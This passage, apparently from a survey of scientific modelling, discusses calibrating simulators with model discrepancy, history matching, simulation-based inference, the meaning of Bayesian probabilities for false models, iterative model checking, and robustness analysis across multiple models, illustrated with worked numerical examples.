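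The division therefore depends on the prior. A prior centred on zero favours values of $b$ that keep the discrepancy small, and these may not be near the true value. In Li and Xiong's *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), the basic version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gave an average estimate of about 0.535 for the machine, even further from 0.65 than the estimate that ignores discrepancy.

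Extrapolation is less reliable for the same reason. Data that stop at $x$ = 4 contain no direct information about the discrepancy at much larger efforts. Far from the data, the predicted discrepancy returns to zero, so the prediction comes from the straight line alone. O'Hagan found the prediction acceptable at $x$ = 6 but worse at larger efforts, and more observations below 4 didn't help.

Knowing something about the error does help. An engineer who understands friction knows that the discrepancy is zero when there is no effort and becomes increasingly negative as the effort grows. O'Hagan and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir built this into the prior by fixing the discrepancy and its slope at zero effort and requiring the slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. With that prior, the estimates are about 0.64. But modellers often calibrate because they know too little, and to extrapolate they also need to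 know how the error behaves where they have no data.

### Fixing the average error

Li and Xiong's 2022 method needs less detailed knowledge. It separates the error that would remain with the true parameters from the error caused by wrong ones. The modeller has to state in advance the average of the remaining error over some range of conditions. They tried this on the simple machine and on a falling ball. The ball's model leaves out air resistance, and its parameter is the strength of gravity, which they set at 10.

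| Assumption about the error at the true parameter | Machine (true value 0.65) | Ball (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None, choose the best fit | 0.566 | 7.41 |
| Its average over all the data is zero | 0.574 | 7.76 |
| Its average over the early part of the data is zero | 0.628 | 8.94 |
| Its average is known exactly | 0.650 | 10 |

The early part means efforts up to 1 for the machine and the first half second for the ball, where friction and air resistance have had little effect. Even rough knowledge of where a model works best is therefore useful. The last row is less helpful in practice, since someone who knew the exact average error could work out the parameter from it. Li and Xiong prove that the parameter is again unidentifiable if the average is left unknown, so the modeller cannot estimate the average from the same data.

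The 2022 method also assumes that the error from using a wrong parameter grows in proportion to how wrong it is. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, add a third component for errors that grow in a more complicated way. They prove that the parameters are identifiable if three conditions hold:

- For each parameter, the modeller chooses a region of conditions and fixes the average of the remaining error there. The default is zero.
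- Changing the parameters changes the average error in those regions, and no two combinations of changes have the same effect.
- The third component averages zero in each region.

In one test with 61 observations and a true parameter value of 2.5, the typical error was about 0.01 with the new method, 0.5 with Kennedy and O'Hagan's and 0.8 with the best fit. However, the remaining error in that test does average zero, so the default assumption held exactly.

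Li and Xiong also tested the new method on an example where the assumption is wrong and the true parameter value is 2. The estimates were still close to 2. This is surprising because a zero average in that example corresponds to a parameter of about 1.82, so the assumption cannot explain the method's accuracy. A likely explanation is that the simulator's formula contains a term that is symmetric around exactly 2. Real simulators don't normally contain such a term, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method works in practice when the assumption is wrong.

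A test on industrial data is more informative about prediction. The data came from mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making computer chips. The mirrors lose reflectance when they get hot, and experiments at high temperatures are expensive and can damage the samples. Li and Xiong fitted five methods to measurements at temperatures up to 400 degrees and predicted the reflectance between 400 and 500. The typical error was 0.011 for the new method, 0.030 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's, and 0.113 for a method that aims at the best-fitting parameters. None of this last method's 90 per cent intervals contained the measured value, although its parameter estimates had appeared very precise.

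Nobody knows the true parameters of these mirrors, so Li and Xiong treat the good predictions as indirect evidence that their estimates are physically meaningful. The simple machine gives reason for caution, because the wrong value of $b$ predicted better than the true one beyond the range of the data.

### Keeping every acceptable value

A modeller can keep every parameter value that reproduces the observations acceptably well, rather than look for a single best one. This is called history matching. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, recommend it especially for parameters that have no single true value, such as tuning parameters.

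Which values of $b$ are acceptable depends on how much discrepancy the modeller allows for. Suppose the engineer has exact measurements of the simple machine at $x$ = 1 and $x$ = 4. With no allowance for discrepancy, $b$ would have to be 0.619 to match the first measurement and 0.542 to match the second, so the engineer would reject the model. If the output may differ from each measurement by 10 per cent, values from 0.557 to 0.596 are acceptable, but this range excludes the true value. An allowance of 20 per cent widens the range to 0.495 to 0.65, which just includes the true value.

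Goldstein and colleagues suggest estimating part of the allowance by experimenting on the simulator itself. The modeller can refine the grid, vary numbers that are usually fixed or add a little random noise at each step, and see how much the output changes. They call this part internal discrepancy. The rest, external discrepancy, comes from things that such experiments can't reveal. The machine's friction is an example, because running a program that computes $bx$ would never show that friction is missing. To estimate external discrepancy, the modeller needs knowledge of the real system.

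### Simulation-based inference

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for each parameter value, but for many simulators that use random numbers, nobody can write one down. On Schelling's board, for example, there is no practical formula for the probability of a particular final pattern given how many similar neighbours the agents want. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, describe how statisticians use simulation itself to get round this. The simplest method, an early form of what is now called simulation-based inference, accepts or rejects parameter values:

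1. Draw a parameter value at random from the prior.
2. Run the simulation with that value.
3. Keep the value if the output is close enough to the real data, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat many times. The values kept are approximately a sample from the posterior.

The mug example shows why this works. Out of 1,000 draws from the prior, about 250 will be plain mugs and 750 double-walled ones. A simulated thermometer reads 71 °C for about 20 per cent of the plain mugs and 4 per cent of the double-walled ones, so the method keeps about 50 plain mugs and 30 double-walled ones. Plain mugs therefore make up 50 of the 80 kept, or 62.5 per cent, the same as Bayes' rule gave.

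The method becomes unreliable when no parameter value reproduces the data. For example, the exact measurements of the simple machine are 0.619 at $x$ = 1 and 2.167 at $x$ = 4, and the simulator computes $bx$ without noise. The best compromise is $b$ = 0.557, which misses both measurements by 0.062. If the tolerance is smaller than that, the program will reject every value, however long it runs. If the engineer raises the tolerance to 0.1, the program accepts values between about 0.519 and 0.567. The accepted values look like an ordinary posterior, but their spread comes from the tolerance the engineer chose, and they exclude the true value of 0.65.

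An empty result is at least a warning, but the modeller may not get one if they compare only a summary of the data, as is common when the data are complicated. For example, if the engineer compares only the sum of the two measurements, $b$ = 0.557 matches it perfectly. A very small tolerance then gives a very precise estimate of the wrong value instead of an empty result.

Newer versions train a neural network on simulated data to do the inference, which avoids discarding most of the runs. If the model is false, the real data may be unlike anything in the training set, and the network may still produce a confident answer.

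Statisticians can check such methods by repeatedly drawing a parameter from the prior, simulating data with it and seeing whether the method's 90 per cent intervals contain the drawn value 90 per cent of the time. Bürkner and colleagues point out that a method that ignored the data and always returned the prior could pass this test, so they also look at how narrow the intervals are. Both checks use data generated by the model, so they are a form of verification. Validating the model still requires comparing its predictions with real data.

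### What the probabilities mean

These calculations are also hard to interpret, because the probability of a hypothesis is normally the probability that it is true. The engineer who fits $bx$ to the machine may know that friction makes every such line false. The rules of probability then require each value of $b$ to have probability zero, which no data can raise. Yet the engineer calculates a posterior in which some values are much more probable than others.

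Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, calls this the interpretive problem and argues that it is common. For example, linguists assign probabilities to family trees in which languages split instantly and never influence each other again, even though they know real languages do not behave this way.

An obvious answer is that the probability belongs to a different claim, such as "0.565 is the best value of $b$", which can be true even if the model is false. Vassend objects that this claim doesn't determine how probable any particular observation is, so it has no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule. Observations that would be independent if the value were true may also no longer be independent if it is only the best. If a coin's probability of landing heads is exactly 0.3, the first toss doesn't help predict the second, but it may help if 0.3 is merely the best value on a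 list. The statistician Stephen Walker proposed a version of this answer in 2013, and Vassend thinks it has the same problem, because the prior concerns which value is best while the likelihood concerns which value is true.

Calling the hypotheses "approximately true" doesn't obviously help either. In an earlier draft, *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (2016), Vassend argued that an absolute notion of approximate truth is hard to fit into Bayesian reasoning, but that Bayesian reasoning can accommodate the idea that some hypotheses are closer to the truth than others.

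#### The closest hypothesis

Vassend proposes keeping the hypotheses and their likelihoods but changing what the probabilities mean. The probability of $b$ = 0.565 becomes the probability that this hypothesis is the closest to the truth of those on the list. These probabilities can add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is false, since one of them can still be the closest.

Closeness depends on what the modeller cares about. Vassend imagines fitting a straight line to the relation between a storm's air pressure and its maximum wind speed, when the true relation is known to be a gently sloping curve. A builder who needs to keep the largest error small can rule out very steep lines in advance. If closeness instead meant the smallest gap between the line and the curve at any point, steep lines would be favoured, because they are more likely to cross the curve somewhere. The prior should therefore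 depend on the purpose as well as the evidence.

For the simple machine, the closest line between efforts of 0.1 and 4 has $b$ = 0.565 if one minimises the average squared error, and about 0.559 if one minimises the largest error. If closeness means having the right slope at small efforts, $b$ is 0.65. This is a problem for the proposal because, with evenly spread data and the usual bell-shaped noise, Bayes' rule moves towards 0.565 whichever measure the engineer has in mind. An engineer who cares about efficiency at small efforts would end up almost certain that the wrong value was the closest. A suitable prior can't prevent this on its own, because enough data will outweigh any prior that doesn't rule out 0.565 altogether, so the likelihood has to suit the purpose too.

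#### Supposing that the model is true

In *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (2019), Jan Sprenger interprets the probability of a hypothesis as how strongly one would believe it if one supposed that some hypothesis in the model were true. For the machine, the posterior from 91 observations means that if work were proportional to effort, $b$ would probably be close to 0.571. This conditional claim can be correct even though work is not proportional to effort and the true $b$ is 0.65. It is the probabilistic counterpart of Beisbart's claim that a simulation's result follows if its assumptions hold.

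Sprenger supports this reading with an example. The probability of two sixes from two rolls of a fair die is 1/36, even if no perfectly fair die exists. Likelihoods are therefore already about imagined situations, and Sprenger treats priors and posteriors the same way.

Vassend objects that Sprenger doesn't explain how to work out a probability under a false supposition. He suggests the standard philosophical approach to statements of the form "if A were the case, B would be", which is to consider the possible world most similar to ours in which A is true. Here, that means asking what $b$ would be in the world most similar to ours in which work is proportional to effort. To answer, one has to decide which similarities matter, just as one had to decide what closeness means. Vassend concludes that the two readings are equivalent, because any ranking of worlds by similarity gives a ranking of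 hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa. According to *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), this is basically correct, although the technical details need correcting.

Sprenger accepts that his account doesn't determine the prior, and sees this as an advantage. People can choose priors by closeness to the truth, by formal rules or by convention, and in each case they first suppose a model. This makes his reading the safer default, because accepting it means claiming less. It also fits simulation-based inference and every other method in which we can use the data only to choose among the runs a model can produce.

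The drawback is that people can't rely on the posterior alone to know what to expect. An engineer could be 99 per cent sure which line is closest, or which line would be true if one of them were, and still predict 3.39 units of work at $x$ = 6 when the machine produces 3.0. Sprenger gives the analogy of an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance and then corrects the answer from experience. In his view, people can use a Bayesian model to work out what they would believe under certain idealising assumptions, but they have to judge separately how well those assumptions fit the world.

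Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation builds part of that judgement into the model. Once the discrepancy is included, the engineer no longer assumes that a straight line is true, so probability can have its ordinary meaning again. But for every value of $b$, some discrepancy curve makes the equation true, so the probability of $b$ = 0.65 has a clear meaning only because $b$ is also the slope of the real curve at small efforts. A tuning parameter has no such independent meaning. The discrepancy is also a simplification. The *Discussion* in the documentation for the software package mogp-emulator describes the discrepancy as a useful tool with no true value of its own.

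## Improving a model by repeated comparison with data

An engineer can add a discrepancy term to allow for friction without describing it, or put friction into the model, refit the model and look for what still doesn't match the data. Modellers often repeat this second process many times. Whether the later models are better depends on what the modellers changed and on whether the next comparison could have shown a poor match.

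### Box's cycle

George Box described this process in his 1976 article "Science and Statistics". A scientist proposes a tentative model, fits it to data, criticises it by looking for where it disagrees with the data, revises it, and repeats the process. Box (1982) distinguished two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism. In estimation, the scientist assumes the model is right and works out which parameter values suit the data. In criticism, the scientist checks whether the model could plausibly have produced data like these.

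Simulation makes criticism much easier, because a program can produce as much imaginary data as the modeller wants. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, describe a modern version of the cycle. In outline:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data with them and see whether the results are believable.
2. Fit the model to the real data, which gives a posterior.
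3. Draw parameter values from the posterior and simulate new data sets of the same size as the real one.
4. Compare the simulated data with the real data.
5. Change the model where they differ, and start again.

The order is looser in practice, and Gelman and colleagues regard hopelessly wrong models as unavoidable steps toward useful ones. *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026), a book-length version, includes sixteen case studies.

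### A hundred days of admissions

Suppose a small hospital counts its emergency admissions each day for 100 days. The daily counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 9. An analyst starts with the Poisson model, in which patients arrive independently at a constant average rate. Its only parameter is the mean, and its variance always equals the mean.

Simulating from a prior can show that it is implausible even if it looks noncommittal. For example, if the analyst's prior for mean daily admissions is a bell curve for the mean's logarithm, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, about one simulated hospital in six averages more than 22,000 admissions a day. A narrower curve, centred on 5 admissions with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, puts 95 per cent of the means between 1.3 and 20. The analyst needs only general knowledge of small hospitals to make this check. Bürkner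 and colleagues describe a version in which the modeller decides beforehand what range is plausible for some summary number. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) advises against making the prior simulations resemble the observed data too closely, since the aim is only to produce plausible data sets.

Fitting the Poisson model gives an estimated mean of 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The analyst can't tell from this estimate that the model is wrong, so she simulates many sets of 100 counts from the fitted model and compares their variances with that of the real data. The simulated variances are near 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The real variance is 9, more than eight standard deviations higher, so the model fails this check.

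The analyst found the model's failure by comparing variances. Comparing means would have been useless, because the fitting had already made the simulated means close to 4.

An obvious replacement is the negative binomial model, which has a second parameter $k$ for dispersion. Its variance is

$$\mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k} = 4 + \frac{16}{3.2} = 9$$

when the mean $\mu$ is 4 and $k$ is 3.2. Simulated variances are now centred on 9, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The uncertainty about the mean also grows from 0.2 to 0.3, so the Poisson model had made the analyst overconfident about the one number it got right.

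The round gives strong evidence that patients do not arrive independently at a constant rate. The evidence for the negative binomial model is much weaker, because the analyst chose 3.2 to produce a variance of 9 and could have matched any other variance above 4 in the same way. The model also does not explain why the counts vary so much. The average rate may change from day to day, or patients may arrive in groups, for example after road accidents. A model with two equally common kinds of day, averaging 1.76 and 6.24 admissions, would also have the right mean and variance.

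| | Poisson | Negative binomial | Quiet and busy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Days in 100 with no admissions | 1.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Days in 100 with 10 or more | 0.8 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Days in ten years with 15 or more | 0.07 | 21 | 4 |

The analyst did not use the number of empty days to choose $k$, so finding seven or eight of them would further support the negative binomial model over the Poisson to some extent, but would hardly count against the model with quiet and busy days. The choice between the negative binomial model and the model with quiet and busy days matters little for planning an ordinary busy day, but it matters a lot for a hospital that can cope with 14 admissions. 100 days of records are too few to decide between them.

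### Discarding parameter settings

Modellers can also criticise the parameter settings while keeping the equations. History matching, which could give a range of acceptable values for the simple machine, has to be done in repeated rounds when the simulator is slow. Goldstein gives the example of an oil reservoir in *Bayesian Linear Uncertainty Analysis for complex computer models*. The inputs describe the rock and its faults, the outputs are the oil, gas and water at the wells, and the company wants to know where to drill new wells. The program has many inputs and runs too slowly for anyone to try every combination.

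Modellers therefore run the simulator at a limited number of settings and fit an emulator to the results. An emulator is a fast statistical formula that estimates the output at settings nobody has tried, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. For each setting $x$ they then calculate an implausibility,

$$I(x) = \frac{|z - E(x)|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{emulator}} + V_{\text{discrepancy}} + V_{\text{observation}}}},$$

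where $z$ is the observation, $E(x)$ is the emulator's estimate and the three variances measure the uncertainty from each source. They commonly discard settings with an implausibility above 3. Then they run the simulator again in the region that is left, fit a more accurate emulator there and repeat the test.

The coffee model is fast enough not to need an emulator, but it can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose $k$ could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10, and a good thermometer reads 71 °C after six minutes, with a typical error of 0.5 degrees. The modeller allows 1 degree for discrepancy, and the first emulator has a typical error of 3 degrees. The combined uncertainty is 3.2 degrees, and the modeller keeps every $k$ that gives a temperature within three times that, or 9.6 degrees, of 71. This leaves values from 0.024 to 0.088. If the next emulator has a typical error of 0.3 degrees, only values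 from 0.042 to 0.065 remain. Even a perfect emulator would barely narrow this range, because the thermometer and the discrepancy already account for nearly all the uncertainty.

The surviving values have not been ruled out, but some may be much less probable than others. If no values survive, the model has failed, given the discrepancy the modeller allowed. The modeller could allow a larger discrepancy, but without an independent reason for it, that only makes the test easier to pass.

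### Checking as attempted refutation

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that the best Bayesian work is close to Karl Popper's account of science, in which people work out what a hypothesis implies and then try to refute it. They say this work does not proceed by using Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of rival models, which is how many philosophers and statisticians think scientists learn.

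Their main reason is that updating only divides probability among the models on the list, as it did with the mugs, so it cannot reveal that all of them are bad. An analyst who considered only Poisson models would become more and more certain that the mean is 4 and never learn that the variance is wrong. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because its likelihood is hard to specify and substantially affects the other probabilities.

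Predictive checks avoid this. The analyst chooses a summary $T$ of the data, such as the variance, and calculates

$$\Pr\left(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\right),$$

the probability that a data set $y^{\text{rep}}$ simulated from the fitted model has a larger value of $T$ than the real data $y$. For the Poisson model this is practically zero. The analyst can therefore reject the model without having another one in mind. The prior is open to the same kind of test, so Gelman and Shalizi treat it as one of the model's assumptions and do not require it to express anyone's beliefs.

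Researchers who improve a model by repeatedly comparing it with data take for granted that it is false, and check it to find out how it fails. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman contrasts this search for faults in a model researchers like with ordinary hypothesis testing, where they usually hope to reject a hypothesis they dislike.

One of Gelman and Shalizi's examples comes from work with the political scientist Gary King on how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. The usual model assumes that redistricting shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. A graph showed that this was wrong, since earlier bias predicted later bias much more strongly where nobody had redrawn the districts. In the revised model, the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias towards either party. The researchers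 revised the model because they saw that it didn't fit the data, without calculating the probability of either model.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checking is essential but denies that it has to be non-Bayesian. He fitted a straight line to 50 points that visibly curved upwards, and measured the curvature by comparing the two end points and the two middle points with the line. Data simulated from the fitted model showed at least as much curvature 11.6 per cent of the time, so this check would not have rejected the line. He then added a curvature term to the model and estimated it at 0.23, clearly above zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.26. He had generated the data from a curve, so the expanded model was right and the check had missed the problem.

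Kruschke concludes that an analyst who sees a misfit should build it into a larger model and use Bayesian estimation to judge whether the addition is warranted. The hospital's analyst can do this by estimating $1/k$ in the negative binomial model and checking whether zero remains plausible, since the Poisson model is the limit as $1/k$ approaches zero. This is good advice once someone has noticed the curve or the spread of the counts and thought of the extra term, but Bayes' rule gives no way to generate new terms. Kruschke answers that noticing a pattern may itself be Bayesian, because some psychologists think that perception works by weighing possible patterns against prior knowledge. That might be true of the analyst's brain, but it doesn't give the analyst a calculation to do.

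In *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi accept part of this. They say that Kruschke may be right that a Bayesian method could compare real and simulated data, and they are interested in automating the comparison. They also concede to Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, that they have no general rule for when a discrepancy is large enough to act on. Richard Morey and colleagues raised a different objection, that an analyst who refuses to treat the prior as a real probability can learn less when the model fails. This objection has some force, because the failure of a prior that was never a serious claim does not refute anyone's beliefs.

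### Using the same data twice

In the workflow, the analyst fits the model to the 100 counts and then checks it against the same counts. Many scientists think that data used to build a model cannot also support it.

Climate modellers have this problem when they tune the numbers in their cloud formulas. Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part six tuning and seasonal contrasts* (2017) discusses a paper on tuning by Frédéric Hourdin and colleagues, and highlights one of its key points, that modellers need to be specific about their targets. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a model matches recent climate on its own merits or because the modellers tuned it to match.

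In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl argue that the ban on double-counting, or using the same data to calibrate a model and to confirm it, is far from obviously right. On a Bayesian account, the same data can do both.

In the example of the two kinds of mug, the thermometer reading of 71 °C made it more probable that the mug was plain, which is calibration. Suppose the coffee might also be in a paper cup, for which $k$ is 0.065 and the program gives 66.1 °C after six minutes. The chance of reading 71 °C would then be about 0.01, compared with an average of 0.08 for the two kinds of mug. The same reading therefore favours a mug over a paper cup by eight to one, which is confirmation. Both results come from a single use of Bayes' rule, so this does not count the reading twice.

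The same arithmetic shows the effect of double-counting. A rival hypothesis might allow $k$ to take any value and make every whole-number reading from 21 to 90 °C equally likely beforehand. The probability of reading 71 is then 1/70, or about 0.014. If the modeller first tunes $k$ to the reading, the probability rises to 0.20, and the tuned hypothesis looks better than "a mug", which has a probability of 0.08. That comparison is unfair, because the modeller could have tuned the rival to match any other reading just as well.

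The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to set a parameter cannot support the general theory behind it. Werndl, in *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, calls such concerns misplaced when scientists compare two models. Worrall's view is nearly right for a hypothesis that could fit anything, but it is wrong for the hypothesis about the mugs, which could not have accounted for a reading of 60.

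Steele and Werndl's argument is logically sound but harder to apply to a real climate model. The calculation has to average over all the settings the modellers might have chosen, and a climate model is too slow to run at all of them. The average also depends on the prior for those settings, and modellers may have little basis for choosing a prior for a number in a cloud formula. Gelman and Shalizi point out that features of a prior that hardly affect the estimates within a model can have huge effects on a comparison between models. A model can also come out ahead in the comparison because the others are worse. Werndl argues that data can also confirm a model against all the alternatives together, but that requires a likelihood for alternatives nobody has thought of. So when climate modellers report only how well the tuned version fits, they cannot use the Bayesian argument to count that fit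 as confirmation.

Cross-validation is a practical compromise. The hospital's analyst could leave out ten days, fit the model to the other ninety, see how well it predicts the missing ten, and repeat until every day has been left out once. Each count helps both to fit the model and to test it, but never in the same round. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, argue that this method preserves part of the intuition against double-counting, whereas one climate study that used classical hypothesis tests calibrated and confirmed its model with the same data.

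### Severe tests

Mayo (2014) describes double-counting as using data to construct a hypothesis that fits them and then counting the fit as evidence. In her view this is not always a mistake. For example, the hospital's analyst used the 100 counts to calculate that admissions averaged 4 a day over that period, and the same counts are excellent evidence for that average. Double-counting is acceptable when the procedure would probably have exposed an error if there had been one. A hypothesis that survives such a procedure has passed a severe test.

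Wendy Parker applies the same standard to simulations when she asks how likely a match would have been if the hypothesis were false. An analyst can ask this about each possible fault separately. Suppose the analyst worries that the hospital had a quiet season of fifty days followed by a busy season of fifty, whereas the negative binomial model treats the days as independent. The variance would not distinguish these cases, because it would be about 9 in both. The correlation between each day's count and the next day's is a much better test. It should be within about 0.2 of zero if the days are independent and around 0.5 if there were two seasons. A correlation of 0.05 would therefore be good evidence against two seasons, even though it comes from the same 100 counts that the analyst used to fit the model.

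A severe test for one fault may be useless for detecting another. No check on these records could severely test the negative binomial model's forecast for days with 15 or more admissions, because even that model predicts fewer than one such day in the whole period. The test that Kruschke's straight line passed was weak because his measure of curvature used only four of the 50 points and so could easily miss a real curve.

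### When another round helps

In 2020 Gelman and several colleagues forecast the American presidential election for *The Economist*. At one point their model gave Joe Biden a 99 per cent chance of winning the national vote. That seemed too high, so they checked the model and found bugs in the code and several things to improve, such as the correlations between states. The revised model gave 98 per cent. Gelman and colleagues say the errors were real, but that they might never have looked for them without the odd forecasts. This is a general weakness of the cycle, because people search hardest for mistakes when a result looks wrong and so are more likely to miss mistakes that produce a plausible result.

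Repeated comparison also makes it more likely that a wrong model will pass a check by accident. Suppose a modeller tries 20 variants of a model, all of them wrong, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one variant passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. Keeping some data back does not prevent this if the modeller looks at them after every attempt, as the hydrologists did when they kept adjusting their models to the half of the data they had reserved for verification.

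Gelman and colleagues reply that they try to justify each change to a model rather than search for the best fit, and that they prefer to combine rival models into one larger model instead of choosing one. They also think that a revised model that has withstood severe tests is often more trustworthy than one that researchers fixed in advance and never tested. That is plausible, but an untested model is a weak standard of comparison. A revised model that has also passed a test on new data is more trustworthy than either.

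A poor fit can come from the fitting procedure as well as the model. Gelman and colleagues, for example, tried to infer the strength of gravity from simulated observations of a planet's orbit. Some runs of the fitting algorithm got stuck at values that matched the observations badly. The model was correct, so changing its law of gravity would have been a mistake. Instead, they held every parameter fixed except the strength of gravity. In this simpler problem, they found that the repeating orbit had created false peaks in the posterior, where the algorithm could get trapped. They then chose better starting values.

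Their golf example includes one revision that explains something and another that only absorbs error. They wanted to predict how likely a golfer is to sink a putt from a given distance. They first used a standard statistical curve, then replaced it with a model based on the geometry of the ball and the hole, in which a putt succeeds if its angle is accurate enough. New data did not fit this model well, so they added a term for how hard the golfer hits the ball. Some misfit remained, so they added an extra error term as a fudge factor. Measuring how far missed putts roll past the hole could test the term for how hard golfers hit the ball. The fudge factor makes the stated uncertainty more realistic, but it does not describe anything golfers do.

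## What agreement and disagreement among models show

After fitting and revising, a modeller often has several models that match the data about equally well. The hospital's analyst had two, which agreed about ordinary busy days but not about extremely busy ones. Scientists who use much larger models trust the forecasts on which the models agree and treat the gap between differing forecasts as a measure of uncertainty, but philosophers dispute both inferences.

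### The intersection of independent lies

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes the method as varying a model's features and studying how its behaviour changes. A result is robust if it persists when those features vary.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave the classic argument for trusting results on which different models agree. A faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they may not know whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that if they lead to similar results, "our truth is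 the intersection of independent lies", meaning that the shared result is less likely to come from any one model's simplifications.

His example of a robust result is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that adds a simple genetic system. His example of a fragile result is that species that multiply faster have smaller average populations. One can derive this from the logistic equation, but the result can reverse if predators remove a fixed share $p$ of the population per unit of time. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, where $K$ is the habitat's capacity and $r$ is the growth rate, so faster growth means a larger population.

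Philosophers more often discuss the Volterra principle. Predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. Vito Volterra explained this with two equations for the numbers of prey $x$ and predators $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\gamma y + \delta xy.$$

The populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of $\gamma/\delta$ prey and $\alpha/\beta$ predators. Fishing that removes both at a rate $p$ changes the averages to $(\gamma + p)/\delta$ and $(\alpha - p)/\beta$, so it increases the prey and reduces the predators. With $\alpha$ = 0.6, $\beta$ = 0.02, $\gamma$ = 0.3 and $\delta$ = 0.003, the averages are 100 prey and 30 predators without fishing, and about 133 prey and 25 predators when $p$ = 0.1.

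These equations let the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. If the modeller adds a limit of 400 prey, fishing still raises the prey from 100 to 133 and lowers the predators from 22.5 to 15. But if the modeller leaves out that limit and instead lets the predators crowd each other, by adding a term $-0.03y^2$ to their equation, fishing lowers the prey from 400 to 383. The principle fails whenever the crowding coefficient is larger than $\beta$. A modeller who had tried only the limit on prey would have thought the principle more general than it is.

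### The objection that all the models are false

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's argument in 1993. If scientists know that one of several models is true, a result that follows from all of them must also be true. But Levins's models are all false, and false models can share a false consequence. Their agreement may reflect a shared assumption, such as the absence of crowding among predators. Orzack and Sober added that models built around a common assumption are not independent.

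They also distinguished deriving a result from observing it. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen accepts that another derivation does not change how well a result fits the observations, so they support it no more strongly than before. In 2025 Orzack and Sober, with McLoone, put the objection in terms of probability. If a set of assumptions implies a result, that implication is a mathematical truth. The standard rules of probability give mathematical truths a probability of 1 from the start, so learning one cannot make anything else more probable.

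Lehtinen replies that this holds only for someone who already knows every consequence of every assumption. Real modellers do not know beforehand whether their result depends on a given simplification, and they learn something when they get the same result without it. According to Beisbart, people can learn from a derivation in this sense.

Modellers who compare models still learn only about the models. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, therefore answered Orzack and Sober by limiting the conclusion to a conditional. The modeller looks for the structure that the agreeing models share, here that predators harm prey and prey benefit predators. The robust theorem is that, other things being equal, a system with that structure will respond to fishing as Volterra described. Modellers test this conditional by varying the other assumptions, but biologists need observations to find out whether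 the fish in the Adriatic have the structure.

This answer is sound, but it depends heavily on the phrase "other things being equal", which has to exclude cases where predators are strongly crowded. A modeller who has never tried adding crowding does not know that these cases must be excluded.

### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that agreement among varied methods supports a result when each new method rules out an explanation that the earlier ones left open. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and then saw the same motion with pollen from other plants and with powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were alike in most respects, so a fault in the way he suspended the grains could have affected all of them. But each new one ruled out another explanation. For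 example, if a vital force in living matter had caused the motion, powdered stone should have stayed still. Physicists eventually concluded that water molecules push the grains about.

On this account, another model is informative if the result should persist on the favoured explanation and disappear on a rival one. Winsberg applied the idea to climate models in 2018. Suppose a model implies that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by more than 2 °C. The result might be correct, or it might be an artefact of the model's formula for clouds, and a scientist thinks these equally probable. A second model with a different cloud formula has a 90 per cent chance of giving the same result if the result is correct, and a 20 per cent chance if it is an artefact. If the second model agrees, the probability that the result is correct rises to

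$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.82.$$

A hundred more models with the original cloud formula might agree either way, and the probability would then stay at 50 per cent.

Lehtinen objects that Schupbach's formal proof requires the modeller to be almost certain in advance that the favoured explanation would make the result persist. The modeller would then learn very little from agreement. The calculation above does not require near-certainty, because it works whenever agreement is more probable on one explanation than on the other.

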